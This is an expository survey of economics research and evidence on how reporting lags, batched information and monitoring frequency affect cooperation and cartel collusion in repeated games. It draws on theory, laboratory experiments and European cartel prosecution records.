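Very short private lags can still change the timing of punishment. *Repeated games with asynchronous monitoring of an imperfect signal* (Fudenberg and Olszewski, 2011) studies a long-lived firm that sells to buyers who care only about the present. Both sides check a record of product failures at random moments, and a failure may mean buyers should stop buying and the firm should stop making an effort. A buyer who reads about a failure from one minute ago knows the firm probably hasn't seen it yet and is still making an effort, so the buyer keeps buying. If the firm checks once an hour on average, the buyer stops only when the failure is at least 42 minutes old (ln 2 hours), because by then the firm is more likely than not to have seen it.

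As both sides check more and more often, this hesitation stops mattering, and the firm can do at least as well as if they always checked together. If the record instead shows only a fluctuating total, such as units sold, the players punish when the change since their last look falls within a certain range. A player whose reading is close to the edge of that range can't tell whether the other's reading fell on the same side. Among the strategies Fudenberg and Olszewski examine, the firm's best payoff then stays strictly lower than with simultaneous checks, even as the difference in timing shrinks to zero. This suggests that agents can coordinate more easily on separate, dated entries than on a running total.

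### A limit on payoffs at a given discount factor

Bhaskar and Obara studied lags of at most one period in a 2011 draft, also with a single long-lived player. The later version, Obara and Bhaskar (2019), *Reputation and Information Lag*, allows longer lags and gives a limit on payoffs for each discount factor. In their model, a firm earns 1 per period if it makes an effort and buyers buy, 1 + G if it shirks and they buy, and nothing if they stay away. A product turns out bad with probability p if the firm makes an effort and with a higher probability q if it shirks. News about each product's quality arrives after a random lag, but everyone receives it together, so the lag isn't private. If both sides use pure strategies, meaning that they don't randomise, the firm's equilibrium payoff is at most

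**1 − [1/(1 + E)] · G/(q/p − 1),**

or zero if this is negative. E is the expected discounted wait, in extra periods, before the first news about any product arrives. The term G/(q/p − 1) is the cost of bad luck. To deter shirking, buyers must sometimes stay away after a bad product, although honest firms make bad products too.

With p = 0.1, q = 0.3 and G = 0.5, the limit is 0.75 without a lag. For δ close to 1, a fixed lag of one period raises it to 0.875, and a fixed lag of five periods raises it to 0.96. With a lag, one threat of punishment can motivate effort in several periods, so an honest firm is punished for bad luck less often. If an honest firm never made a bad product, p would be zero and the lag would not raise the limit.

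A variable lag helps less than a fixed one with the same average. Suppose half the reports appear at once and half are two periods late. The average lag is still one period, but the expected wait for the first news about any product is only 0.75 periods, because a later product's report may arrive first. The limit falls from 0.875 to 0.857.

The firm can reach the limit only if it is patient enough, and Obara and Bhaskar don't calculate how patient. In the example without a lag, the best strategy works from δ ≈ 0.77. For a fixed lag of K periods, they describe a simple strategy in which buyers may punish only if all the products in a block of K + 1 periods are bad. Under their incentive condition, this strategy requires a δ of at least about 0.983 for a lag of one period, and within about two millionths of 1 for a lag of five. If each period were an hour and interest were negligible, the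 firm in the five-period case would have to expect to stay in business for about 60 years. Other strategies may require less patience. The 2019 draft derives the limit informally and omits the formal proofs of the limit and of the effect of variability.

### What a publication deadline changes

A log can remove much of this uncertainty if every entry shows when the action took place and the operator guarantees a latest publication time. Suppose the three sellers' log publishes every sale within 12 hours. When B reads about A's noon sale at 1 p.m., it knows that C will be able to read about the sale by midnight, and C knows the same about B. They can both keep charging 10 until midnight, then drop their prices together and raise them together a day later. They respond as if they shared a single lag of 12 hours. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (2012) calls systems like this "synchronous"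 because agents have accurate clocks and know the limits on delivery times.

Guaranteed delivery can help even without accurate clocks. In an example from Gonczarowski and Moses, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions are good and sends a messenger, who takes one to two hours. The generals can't reach strict common knowledge before sundown, but the first can safely start preparing when the messenger leaves, and the second when the messenger arrives, because both will be ready in time.

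The drawback of a deadline is that agents who rely on it must wait as long as the slowest entry could take. Three sellers who threaten a permanent price war can sustain collusion if δ^k ≥ 2/3, which allows a response time of up to 3 hours at an hourly δ of 0.9 and up to 40 hours at 0.99. If entries are guaranteed to appear within 12 hours, sellers with a δ of 0.9 can't collude by waiting for the deadline, even if almost every entry appears within an hour. They would have to react sooner and risk the kind of confusion that B and C ran into.

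Bounded lags also cause fewer problems in markets where conditions change. In *Games with Delays*, Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015) study games whose circumstances change from one period to the next and are always visible to every player. If signals are timestamped and the delay has a finite limit, the equilibrium payoffs of the game without delays remain equilibrium payoffs when signals are delayed. This result holds for players who care about long-run average payoffs, but it doesn't cover players who discount future payoffs, because the same circumstances may take indefinitely long to return.

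Existing logs only partly meet these conditions. An Ethereum block records when a rating was posted but not when the job took place. Clients have no deadline for posting ratings, and website owners have none for checking certificate logs. An operator who added job dates and deadlines would help honest buyers, because everyone could see by the deadline why a buyer had refused to deal with a cheat. The same changes would also help a cartel tell a punishment from a new price cut. Removing the dates or deadlines would make coordination harder for both honest buyers and cartels.

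## When does late or batched information make collusion easier?

In Obara and Bhaskar's model, the firm could earn more with a reporting lag, because buyers who read several results together punished bad luck less often. A cartel can gain from delay in the same way, provided its members rely on noisy signals, so that a member who keeps to the agreement sometimes appears to be cheating.

### Price wars without a culprit

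In 1964 George Stigler described sellers who agree on a price and then secretly cut it. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, use his model and assume that firms observe neither the prices nor the sales of their rivals. Economists have recognised since Stigler that this lack of information may destabilise a cartel (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*).

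Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how a cartel can still survive. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and all of them see one market price, which depends on total output and chance. The firms agree to limit production and to start a price war whenever the price falls below a set level. If the threat is strong enough, no firm overproduces, but the price sometimes falls below that level by chance and the war begins anyway. Every firm can work out that nobody cheated, because cheating would have been unprofitable. They still carry out the price war because, if low prices went unpunished, each firm would have a reason to overproduce.

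The best scheme in which all firms always behave alike has only two regimes, collusion and price war. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, firms in a price war produce far more than ordinary competitors would because very low prices make a return to collusion more likely.

These wars enforce the cartel's agreement, but members who haven't cheated lose profit in them. A delay helps the cartel if it reduces those losses enough to outweigh the weaker threat of punishment.

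### Three changes that perfect monitoring makes equivalent

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares the effects of lowering the interest rate, shortening the period over which agents hold their actions fixed, and shortening the lag before they receive accumulated information. Under perfect monitoring, these three changes are equivalent because each gives more weight to future punishment.

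When monitoring is noisy, lowering the interest rate, shortening the period over which actions are held fixed, and shortening the reporting lag no longer have equivalent effects. Pearce and colleagues find that a lower interest rate still always increases the possibilities for cooperation, but when the rate is already small, the other two changes always reduce them. Their earlier discussion paper (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1988) adds that shortening the period can destroy all incentives to cooperate if reports arrive at the end of each period, and that less frequent reporting can make cooperation much more efficient.

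A lower interest rate makes agents care more about the future but doesn't change their evidence. If they act or read more often, they have less evidence each time they judge each other.

### What it costs to keep two sellers honest

Suppose two sellers on the job platform have agreed to take few jobs at a high price. Each earns 2 an hour while both comply and nothing in a price war. A seller that secretly takes extra jobs earns g = 1 on top of the 2 for each hour it does so. The log shows only whether the going rate in each hour was normal or low, not who sold what. The rate is low with probability p = 0.2 when both comply and q = 0.4 when one cheats.

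If each result appears at once, the sellers can answer a low rate with a price war that costs each of them W in future profit. Cheating for an hour raises the chance of a war by q − p, so the threat works if W(q − p) ≥ g. The smallest sufficient W is 1/0.2 = 5. Honest sellers suffer this war with probability p each hour, which costs them an average of

pW = g/(q/p − 1)

per hour. With these numbers the cost is 1, half of what collusion earns. The same expression was the cost of bad luck in Obara and Bhaskar's limit.

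Now suppose the platform releases results in batches of T hours, and the sellers start a price war only if all T results are low. Honest sellers face a war with probability p^T. A seller that cheats in one of the T hours raises this to p^(T−1)·q, so W must satisfy

W·p^(T−1)·(q − p) ≥ g.

If W is just large enough, honest sellers expect to lose p^T·W = g/(q/p − 1) per batch. That is exactly what they lost per hour before, but it now pays for T hours of good behaviour. The cost per hour is

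**(1/T) · g/(q/p − 1).**

For T = 3, the war must cost each seller 125, or more than 60 hours of collusive profit, but it follows only 0.8% of honest batches. The expected loss is 1 per batch, or a third per hour, so each seller keeps about 1.67 an hour instead of 1. Sellers lose less because the same threat deters cheating in all three hours. In each hour, a seller knows none of the batch's results, so it has to assume that its own conduct could decide whether the war comes.

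A seller does worse by cheating more than once in a batch, because each extra hour of cheating doubles the chance of a war. Cheating in one hour gains 1 and adds 1 to the expected punishment, cheating in two hours gains 2 and adds 3, and cheating in all three gains 3 and adds 7.

Impatience changes the calculation slightly, because a seller that cheats in the first hour of a batch waits longest for the price war. The cost per hour becomes (1 − δ)/(1 − δ^T) times g/(q/p − 1), which approaches the simpler formula as δ approaches 1.

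The saving depends on hiding the signals from every seller until the batch ends. Rahman's *The Power of Communication* (2014) points out that the scheme breaks down if signals aren't delayed. Once the sellers see a single normal hour, they know the batch can't be all low, and both can cheat safely until the next batch begins.

### How long a useful batch can be

The war must cost a seller W = g/[p^(T−1)(q − p)], which grows as 1/p^(T−1). In the example, each extra hour in the batch multiplies this loss by five. But a seller can't lose more than all its future profit, which is worth V/(1 − δ) if it earns V an hour on average. The table shows how patient the two sellers must be for a war of that size to be possible.

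| Hours per batch (T) | Cost of the war to each seller (W) | Chance of a war after an honest batch | Average cost per hour if δ is near 1 | Lowest hourly δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 25 | 4% | 0.50 | 0.947 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.8% | 0.33 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.16% | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.03% | 0.20 | 0.9994 |

At δ = 0.99, the longest batch these sellers can enforce in this way is three hours, and at 0.999 it is only four. At 0.9, they can sustain the agreement with hourly results but not with three-hour batches, even if they start the war after one or two low results. The same change in the platform's publishing schedule would therefore raise the profits of a patient cartel and break up an impatient one.

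The limit applies to the rule that every result must be bad, and sellers with a long batch can use gentler rules. The laboratory game in *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) can be used to check the formula. Two players earn 15 each per period if both cooperate, and a player who defects gains 5. A public signal is bad a quarter of the time if both cooperate and half the time otherwise. Enforcement costs each player 5 under the formula, so the pair can earn at most 20 of a possible 30. This matches the maximum that the paper gives for standard equilibria without delay.

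According to the paper's calculations, the pair could earn more than 29 if the signals arrive in blocks of 100. The all-bad rule would give them at most 28, because the game ends with probability 1/700 after each period and the players can therefore enforce the rule only for batches of up to five. To reach 29, they would have to count the bad signals in each block of 100 and punish when the number was far above the expected 25.

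### When agents act faster than evidence accumulates

How much shorter periods hurt cooperation depends on the kind of news. In the model of Pearce and colleagues, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe it, signals of a single type arrive at random moments, and in a short period the players see at most one. If a signal is bad news, some cooperation survives however often they act. Suppose customers complain 0.2 times an hour when both sellers comply and 0.4 times when one cheats. Halving the period halves the probability of a complaint in both cases, so their ratio, q/p, stays at about 2 and enforcement still costs about 1 an hour.

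If signals are good news, the sellers have to punish its absence, but short periods often pass without good news even when both comply. Suppose good news arrives on average twice an hour when both comply and once every two hours when one cheats. Enforcement costs 0.29 an hour if they decide hourly, 0.90 if they decide every half hour, and 2.2 if they decide every quarter of an hour, which is more than collusion earns.

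Market prices usually fluctuate continuously. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that in this case two firms cannot collude at all if they can change their output often enough. As the period between decisions shrinks, the firms' best equilibrium profit falls to the competitive level. The result requires that noisy news arrives continuously, without sudden events, and that this news depends only on total supply, so it doesn't show which firm overproduced.

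A shorter period reduces the gain from cheating in proportion, which should make deterrence easier. But the average price over a shorter period is a much noisier signal of firms' conduct. Once periods are short, the chance of a false alarm in each one falls only roughly with the square root of its length. If firms decide a hundred times as often, then in each period they earn a hundredth as much but are about a tenth as likely to start an unnecessary price war.

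Suppose, for example, that collusion earns each seller 2 an hour and cheating gains 1 an hour. Cheating lowers the hourly average price by one standard deviation of its normal fluctuation. The harshest possible price war costs each seller 20, and the sellers start it when the average price in the last period falls below a cutoff. They set the cutoff as low as they can while still deterring cheating. If we ignore discounting within a period, the costs are as follows.

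| Time between decisions | Chance of a false alarm per period | Cost of enforcement per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.08% | 0.002 |
| 1 hour | 0.46% | 0.09 |
| 6 minutes | 0.34% | 0.68 |
| 36 seconds | 0.13% | 2.6 |

When sellers make decisions every 36 seconds, enforcing collusion costs more than collusion earns. Collusion also fails when periods are very long, because a seller that cheats for 20 hours gains as much as it could lose in the price war. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also find, in their own model, that collusive profits are highest at an intermediate period length.

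Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why firms that can act every minute can't copy slower ones just by agreeing to review the price once an hour. One review of the whole hour would be more efficient than two half-hourly reviews, since a good half hour could make up for a slightly bad one, but the firms wouldn't stick to the agreement. A firm that sees a high price in the first half hour knows that a price war has become unlikely, so it produces more in the second. It also expects its rival to cut back after a low price, which means the rival would give up some sales to help avert the war. Both firms therefore overproduce from the start. A delayed record prevents this by keeping the early prices from them.

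The firms can't avoid price wars by making the suspect compensate the victim, because they can't tell from a low price which of them overproduced. Suppose they take turns as monopolist, and a low price extends the current monopolist's turn, to punish the other firm for suspected secret production. The monopolist then has a reason to overproduce and push the price down itself. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that even binding payments that depend on the price don't help.

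The cartel that sold the amino acid lysine began by setting a target price and watching the market. When prices were low, the European firms blamed the American firm ADM. ADM was in fact overproducing, but the European firms had no way to tell who was responsible. The members then had a trade association collect each firm's output every month, and a firm that had sold more than its allotment had to buy from those that had sold less. This changed both how often the members received information and what it told them, so the case can't show how much the monthly interval contributed.

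The named figures probably mattered a lot. In *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004) analyse cartels of this type, whose members can see one another's sales but not prices. They find that punishments that treat all firms alike can't sustain any collusion, and consider an asymmetric punishment instead.

### Keeping the score secret

Collusion becomes possible again in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market if the firms can communicate through a mediator, such as a trade association. Rahman offers two methods, which he calls infrequent coordination and secret monitoring.

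In infrequent coordination, the mediator divides time into blocks. In every period of a block, it privately tells each firm how much to produce, usually half the monopoly output but occasionally a little more or less. The mediator also keeps a hidden score for each firm, which moves up or down at random. When the price rises, the odds of each move depend on what the mediator told the other firm. Rahman chooses these odds so that an obedient firm's score tends neither to rise nor to fall, while any deviation makes it tend to rise. At the end of the block, the mediator reveals everything, and a firm whose score exceeds a threshold loses future profit.

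Each firm sees the same prices as the mediator, but it can't work out its own score without knowing its rival's instructions, so it never feels safe enough to cheat. Keeping the instructions secret has the same effect as a platform holding back a batch of information, even though prices are public throughout.

The arithmetic is also similar to that for a batch. After a block of length c, an obedient firm's score exceeds the threshold with probability 1 − Φ(z√c), where Φ is the normal distribution function and z sets the threshold. If z is 1, this probability is 16% for c = 1, 2.3% for c = 4 and 0.13% for c = 9. Rahman's formulas imply that the cost of enforcement per unit of time falls roughly as 1/c, just as it fell as 1/T before, while the required punishment grows exponentially with c.

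The score works because it adds up many weak signals. If the price moves once a second, nearly half of its moves are downward even when everyone complies. A rule that punished only when every signal in an hour was bad would be useless, because 3,600 falls in a row practically never happen, with or without cheating.

The construction relies on very patient firms. It also assumes that firms can't deviate by arbitrarily small amounts, for instance because they produce in discrete quantities. Its condition for detecting every deviation fails for some demand curves, including linear ones. The mediator is less essential, since the firms could tell each other their intentions directly at the end of each block.

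Secret monitoring needs a delay of only one period. *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (Rahman, 2014) explains how it works for two partners whose joint result depends on how many of them cooperate. A mediator usually tells both to cooperate, but occasionally it secretly tells one to defect. If the result is then bad, the partner told to cooperate gives up future profit to the other, so no profit is lost in a price war. But this requires a signal that lets the mediator recognise obedient partners, whereas infrequent coordination can work without one.

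Real cartels have used intermediaries and slow reports. Rahman cites a review of 22 major European cartel decisions from 2000 to 2005, which found that at least half the cases involved trade associations or other outside facilitators. One producer reported its citric acid sales to an association every month, and Swiss accountants audited the figures every year. In a steel cartel, by contrast, competing distributors often reported breaches within a few hours. These cases don't show that any cartel chose slow reporting to have fewer price wars, since monthly reports may simply have been cheaper to compile.

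The theory also implies that a lack of retaliation against cheating doesn't show that a cartel failed, because members who coordinate infrequently let cheating pass until the end of the block. This weakens the argument, made by lawyers for accused firms, that a cartel can't have worked if its members took business from one another without provoking retaliation.

### Cartels that choose to see less

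Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator, and each secretly added its own sales. They saw only the final total, so each firm could work out its own market share but not the others'. Firms in the plasterboard, copper plumbing tube and low-density polyethylene cartels reported to intermediaries that returned only aggregate figures. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) ask why firms that were already breaking the law would choose not to see one another's figures.

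They argue that detailed figures help a cartel detect cheating and adjust its prices to current conditions, but also help each member work out when and where cheating would be most profitable. This last effect can outweigh the others when members divide the market among themselves. In the choline chloride cartel, for example, the European and North American firms agreed to leave each other's home markets. Each firm needs to know the demand in its own market and will notice if a rival enters it, so details about other markets are useful to it only for cheating.

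Suppose two sellers each keep to their own region and earn an average of 6 a month there. Invading the other region brings in an extra 10 for one month if demand there is high and 2 if it is low, with equal probability. The invasion ends the agreement, after which both earn nothing. A seller that doesn't know the state of demand expects to gain 6 by invading, so it keeps to its own region if 6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 0.5. If the seller learns from last month's sales figures that demand is high, the gain is 10 and the threshold rises to 0.625.

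Delay could serve the same purpose as the calculator. If demand changes quickly, sales figures that are several months old are little help in deciding where to invade now. This is an inference from the model, but it fits Sugaya and Wolitzky's finding, in examples with all three effects, that a cartel should want less information when demand is more persistent. They also find that more patient cartels should want more information. Only the sales figures would have to be delayed, because members still need to hear about an invasion quickly.

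A result by Michihiro Kandori seems to contradict this. If firms respond only to public signals, more precise signals never hurt them, because they can always agree to act on a blurred version. Sugaya and Wolitzky reply that nobody can force a firm to ignore details it has learned privately. Kandori's result doesn't apply to the batching schemes for a similar reason. Sellers can agree to start a price war only after three low results, but they can't agree to forget the first result when they choose what to do in the second hour.

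The evidence that cartels deliberately keep information private is suggestive at best. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the statistical link between divided markets and coarse information as weak, and in other work they show that transparency is best for cartels in some standard models with linear demand. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) gives a firmer example. It studies a bidding ring that kept the planned winning bid secret from the designated losers when defection was a concern. A loser that wanted to defect had to guess how low to bid and might still not win.

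Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that a cartel may not need to share much data, although firms under investigation sometimes argue that they shared too little to have colluded.

### How much can any scheme achieve?

Batches, blocks and hidden scores rearrange the evidence about cheating without adding to it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit that depends on how much evidence there is in total:

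**deviation gain ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].**

*Detectability* measures how much a deviation changes the distribution of signals. For a signal that is either good or bad, it is (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)], which is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25 for the two sellers with p = 0.2 and q = 0.4. The payoff variance measures how much an agent's earnings fluctuate over the whole course of play. The formula includes it because agents can't deter one another from deviating unless earnings sometimes change in response to signals.

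Suppose the two sellers spend a share x of their time in price wars and the rest colluding, with each period weighted by the discount factor. Cheating is tempting only during collusion, so the average gain from cheating is 1 − x and its average detectability is 0.25(1 − x). Earnings are either 2 or 0, so their variance is 4x(1 − x). Putting these into the formula gives x ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.99, the sellers must spend at least 1% of their time in price wars, which costs each of them about 0.02 an hour. They lose 1 an hour with hourly results and about 0.34 with batches of three, so a better scheme might save them much more than simple batching does, though the formula doesn't show that such a scheme exists.

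Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the limit holds even in a version of the game where a mediator collects every signal and the players see none, so it holds under any schedule of delays.

The limit also explains why acting faster doesn't make agents more patient in any useful sense. If they cut each period in half and the news arrives continuously, both detectability and 1 − δ fall by about half, so their ratio stays the same. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if the ratio is too small, no outcome can be much better than the one-off game allows. As a partial converse, they prove that if the ratio is large enough and each player's conduct has its own separate signal, players who all see the same signals can sustain any outcome that everyone prefers to the one-off equilibrium. A market price that depends only on total supply doesn't provide separate signals, which is why rapid decisions can still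 ruin a cartel that has plenty of evidence overall.

### Exact records and noisy ones

The effect of a delay depends first on what the log records. If it records each seller's actions exactly, sellers who keep to the collusive agreement never appear to be cheating, so a delay prevents no mistaken punishments and only weakens the threat that deters cheating. The exception is a market that sellers have divided among themselves, where delaying exact sales figures may make them less useful to a seller who wants to cheat.

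A delay can strengthen the cartel if the log records noisy outcomes, such as complaints, ratings or an average price. For the two sellers, with an hourly δ of 0.99 and a log of the noisy going rate, moving from hourly results to three-hour batches raises profit from 1 an hour to 1.66. With an exact log, they earn the full 2 an hour whether the entries appear at once or three hours late, and collusion survives response times of up to 109 hours. Chrysanthos Dellarocas has shown that honest traders can gain in the same way from less frequent updates to ratings.

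Batching helps the cartel only if its members are patient and none of them can get the information earlier. Ratings on a public blockchain are poorly suited to this because any seller can read them as clients post them. A private platform that withholds its noisy statistics from everyone and publishes them at fixed intervals would suit a patient cartel much better.

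## What happened in laboratories and real markets when information came faster or slower?

In theory, batching helps a patient cartel, but only if its members find a suitable rule and trust one another to follow it while nobody can see the results. Evdokimov and Rahman tested whether people can do this. Of the evidence below, their experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a reporting lag, because they changed when players saw a signal and kept the payoffs, the signal and the pace of decisions the same.

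### A delay of fifteen seconds

The 248 subjects, students at the University of Minnesota, played in anonymous pairs. Each pressed one button to cooperate or another to defect, and could switch at any time. In each 0.15-second period, two cooperators earned 15 points each and two defectors earned 2 each. If only one player defected, that player earned 20 and the other earned nothing. The only feedback was the noisy shared signal, which moved up for a good result and down for a bad one. Players couldn't see each other's choices or their own running totals.

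In one treatment, the signal moved on the screen in real time. In another, players saw nothing until the end of each 15-second block, when they received all 100 movements. Matches averaged 105 seconds of play, so each block covered about a seventh of a match. Two further treatments, one live and one delayed, let players announce before each block how often they would cooperate and how they would respond to the signal. A fifth treatment slowed the live game to one period per second without changing earnings per second.

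| Treatment | Subjects | Time spent cooperating | Points per player per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live signal | 64 | 56% | 9.9 |
| Delayed signal | 46 | 46% | 8.6 |
| Live signal, announcements | 44 | 67% | 11.3 |
| Delayed signal, announcements | 52 | 57% | 10.0 |
| Live signal, slow play | 42 | 53% | 9.6 |

The cooperation rates and points come from the paper's regressions, which assume that the delay has the same effect with and without announcements. The delay cut cooperation by about 10 percentage points, and announcements raised it by about 11. Slower play made no significant difference. In a pilot with 66 subjects and different parameters, a delay also lowered earnings.

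In theory the delay should have let the players earn more, and a weaker threat of punishment can't explain why they earned less. With exact signals, cooperation would have required δ^k ≥ (20 − 15)/(20 − 2) ≈ 0.28, and δ^k was still 0.87 with a response time of 100 periods. By the end of a block the evidence was nearly exact, since two steady cooperators could expect about 25 downward movements and a pair with a steady defector about 50, give or take five.

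Much of the gap was already present in the players' opening choices. When Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for these, the effect of the delay on the share of time both players cooperated fell from 9 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The delay may have made players less willing to start cooperating. Cooperators who meet a defector earn nothing until they notice. With a live signal, they can be fairly sure after six seconds, when they have seen only about 20 upward movements out of 40 instead of the expected 30. With a delayed signal, they must wait for the end of the block. If this explanation is right, a lag harms honest players in a way the threshold formula leaves out, because the formula compares only a cheat's gain and loss. The experiment can't confirm this, because the delay may have changed the opening choices without reducing cooperation through them.

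The students also had little chance to learn how to use a delay. On average they played between two and nine paid matches, depending on the treatment, and their cooperation hardly changed from match to match. Punishing only when every result was bad could not work with blocks this long. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that even a three-second block would have required matches averaging more than 1,000 years. Players therefore had to find a suitable cutoff for the number of bad results and trust their partners to use it too. A cartel with accountants and years of practice might do better. The two delayed treatments also ran for only three sessions each, so the estimate is based on few independent groups.

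### Waiting before acting

When players see each other's actions exactly, quick reactions help them cooperate. In an experiment by Friedman and Oprea, median cooperation reached about 90% when subjects could adjust their actions almost continuously, but was close to zero when they could adjust only once. In *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) asked whether noisy monitoring changes this.

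At Tilburg University, pairs of students acted as sellers who each supplied 3 or 4 units. Each could expect to earn 2 per period if both supplied 3, and nothing if both supplied 4. If one supplied 4 and the other 3, the first could expect to earn 4 and the second to lose 1. The students saw only the market price. When one seller cheated by supplying 4, the expected price fell by one unit, but random shocks moved the price by at least that much 44% of the time.

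Depending on the treatment, the sellers fixed their quantities for one, two or three periods at a time and saw the prices for those periods together at the end. The match then continued with a probability of 0.90, 0.82 or 0.74. There were 18 sessions of 16 students, and each student played seven matches. In half the sessions, the partners could text each other for two minutes before each match.

Bigoni and colleagues chose numbers for which theory allows collusion only with two-period blocks, but the margin is very thin. Suppose that the sellers start a permanent price war when the average price in a block falls below a cutoff. Let α be the chance of a war after an honest block and β the chance after a block in which one seller cheated. Cheating doesn't pay if

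**β − 2α ≥ (1 − δ)/δ,**

where δ is the chance that the match continues. False alarms count twice because they make the war less specific to cheating and also reduce the future profit that a cheat puts at risk. The table compares this requirement with the highest value of β − 2α that any cutoff can achieve. Both are own arithmetic from the experiment's parameters.

| Periods per block | Required β − 2α | Highest possible β − 2α | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Initial joint cooperation with chat |
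|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 28% | 70% | 2.9 periods |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.225 | 24% | 74% | 5.9 periods |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.323 | 23% | 66% | 3.1 periods |

With two-period blocks, the best cutoff meets the requirement with 2% to spare, and with one-period blocks it falls 1% short. Students could hardly have noticed such a small difference. Bigoni and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives may have varied too little between treatments. If the sellers had seen each other's quantities, collusion would have required only δ ≥ 1/2 and would have been possible in all three treatments.

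Without chat, cooperation was low in all treatments and did not differ significantly between them. Chat nearly tripled cooperation, but the raw rates still did not differ significantly between treatments. Pairs with two-period blocks did keep up their initial cooperation for about twice as long as the others, but their matches also happened to last longer. After adjusting for match length, the researchers found that overall cooperation with two-period blocks was 11 percentage points higher than with one-period blocks and 13 points higher than with three-period blocks. The advantage in initial cooperation over one-period blocks was no longer significant. These results weakly support the theory, and timing had a small effect compared with chat.

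Students discussed or promised waiting for more evidence before punishing a low price in 18.5% of chats before matches with one-period blocks, compared with 9.5% for two-period and 4.8% for three-period blocks. One wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". In theory such promises should fail, because a partner who expects patience can cheat more safely. Yet with one- and two-period blocks, pairs who had this conversation cooperated for longer. Agreeing to wait may have helped prevent early punishment, as a batched record does by hiding early results, or pairs who were going to cooperate anyway may have been more likely to talk this way.

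The design cannot separate the effect of slower information from that of slower decisions, because players received prices only when they could act on them. Bigoni and colleagues suggest an experiment that fixes the pace of decisions and varies only how often information arrives. Evdokimov and Rahman had already run an experiment of this type, in which slower information did harm.

### How often cartels exchanged figures

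Real cartels have more time to learn than students in experiments do, and prosecution records show how their members checked on one another. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) draws on about 20 European Commission decisions, and *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) catalogues 41 international cartels that the Commission fined. Most of these cartels systematically exchanged data on sales volumes, at intervals ranging from a week to a year.

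| Cartel | Regular exchange of figures | Other contact |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beams | orders weekly, deliveries quarterly | monitoring committee met 7–9 times a year |
| Vitamins A and E | monthly | weekly telephone calls |
| Citric acid | monthly | frequent bilateral contact |
| Lysine | monthly | meetings at least quarterly |
| Zinc phosphate | monthly | about four meetings a year |
| Belgian beer | monthly | two or three meetings a year |
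| Vitamin B5 | quarterly, later monthly | meetings normally quarterly |
| Organic peroxides | quarterly | working meetings 3–4 times a year |
| Plasterboard | yearly, then half-yearly, then quarterly | irregular meetings and calls |
| Choline chloride | at meetings every three to six months | calls every one to three weeks |
| Sorbates | at least twice a year | bilateral meetings and calls |
| Vitamin D3 | every 6 to 12 months | two meetings a year |

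The lag between a sale and its report can vary even when the interval between reports is fixed. Citric acid producers sent in each month's sales by the seventh day of the following month, so a sale on 1 March could take up to 37 days to reach the others, and one on 31 March up to seven.

All these intervals are short compared with the delays that the calendar-time formula allows. At 5% interest, and with no other reason to be impatient, the five lysine producers could have tolerated a delay of about four and a half years. Yet Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels often made great efforts to report more frequently. Either the members were much less confident that the cartel would last than this calculation assumes, or they wanted prompt figures for reasons other than deterrence.

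One such reason, which Harrington describes, is that frequent reports helped cartel members correct one another before they had to punish anyone. The simple trigger-strategy models ignore this use. Several cartels monitored sales every month but settled accounts only once a year, when a firm that had exceeded its quota had to buy from firms that had fallen short. The monthly figures let a firm on course to exceed its quota slow its sales before the settlement, and in the vitamin A and E cartel, the other members expected it to do so.

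The citric acid producers had exchanged monthly figures since March 1991, but at a meeting in November they found that Haarmann & Reimer was so far ahead that it would have to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. The firm resisted, and complied only after the cartel's chairman warned that a refusal would destroy the trust on which they all depended. The response time was much longer than the reporting lag because the members had agreed to wait. Accounts of the lysine cartel differ on its response time. Harrington and Montero (2014) describe quotas that the members enforced quarterly, while Harrington quotes an executive's testimony about a settlement at the end of the year.

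Members could detect other kinds of cheating without the reports. If a cartel assigned each customer to one supplier, that supplier soon knew when the customer bought elsewhere. Salesmen in the industrial gas cartel could read a rival's markings on the cylinders at a customer's premises. One plasterboard producer's sales team gathered information on competitors' prices every day. A firm that poached customers or cut prices openly could therefore face a response within days, even if the cartel compared sales volumes only once a quarter.

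Cheating on volumes could stay hidden for much longer, because members reported their own sales. Cheil, a lysine producer, claimed that it had understated its sales in every report. A 1994 memo showed that Ajinomoto, in the same cartel, had hidden 3,500 tons from the auditors. The sorbates producers noticed that Japan's export statistics exceeded the sales the Japanese members had declared, but those members had no similar check on Hoechst, their German partner. When an entry is false, the delay that matters is the time until somebody audits it, and publishing the entry sooner does little to shorten that time.

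### Did faster reports make cartels stronger?

Some theorists have argued that more frequent information can harm a cartel by helping its members fine-tune their cheating. Levenstein and Suslow found no sign that the cartels they studied worried about this. When reports raised suspicions, members arranged to talk sooner. The sorbates producers met in March 1981 and, after what they called "aggressive moves" by Hoechst, brought their autumn meeting forward to June.

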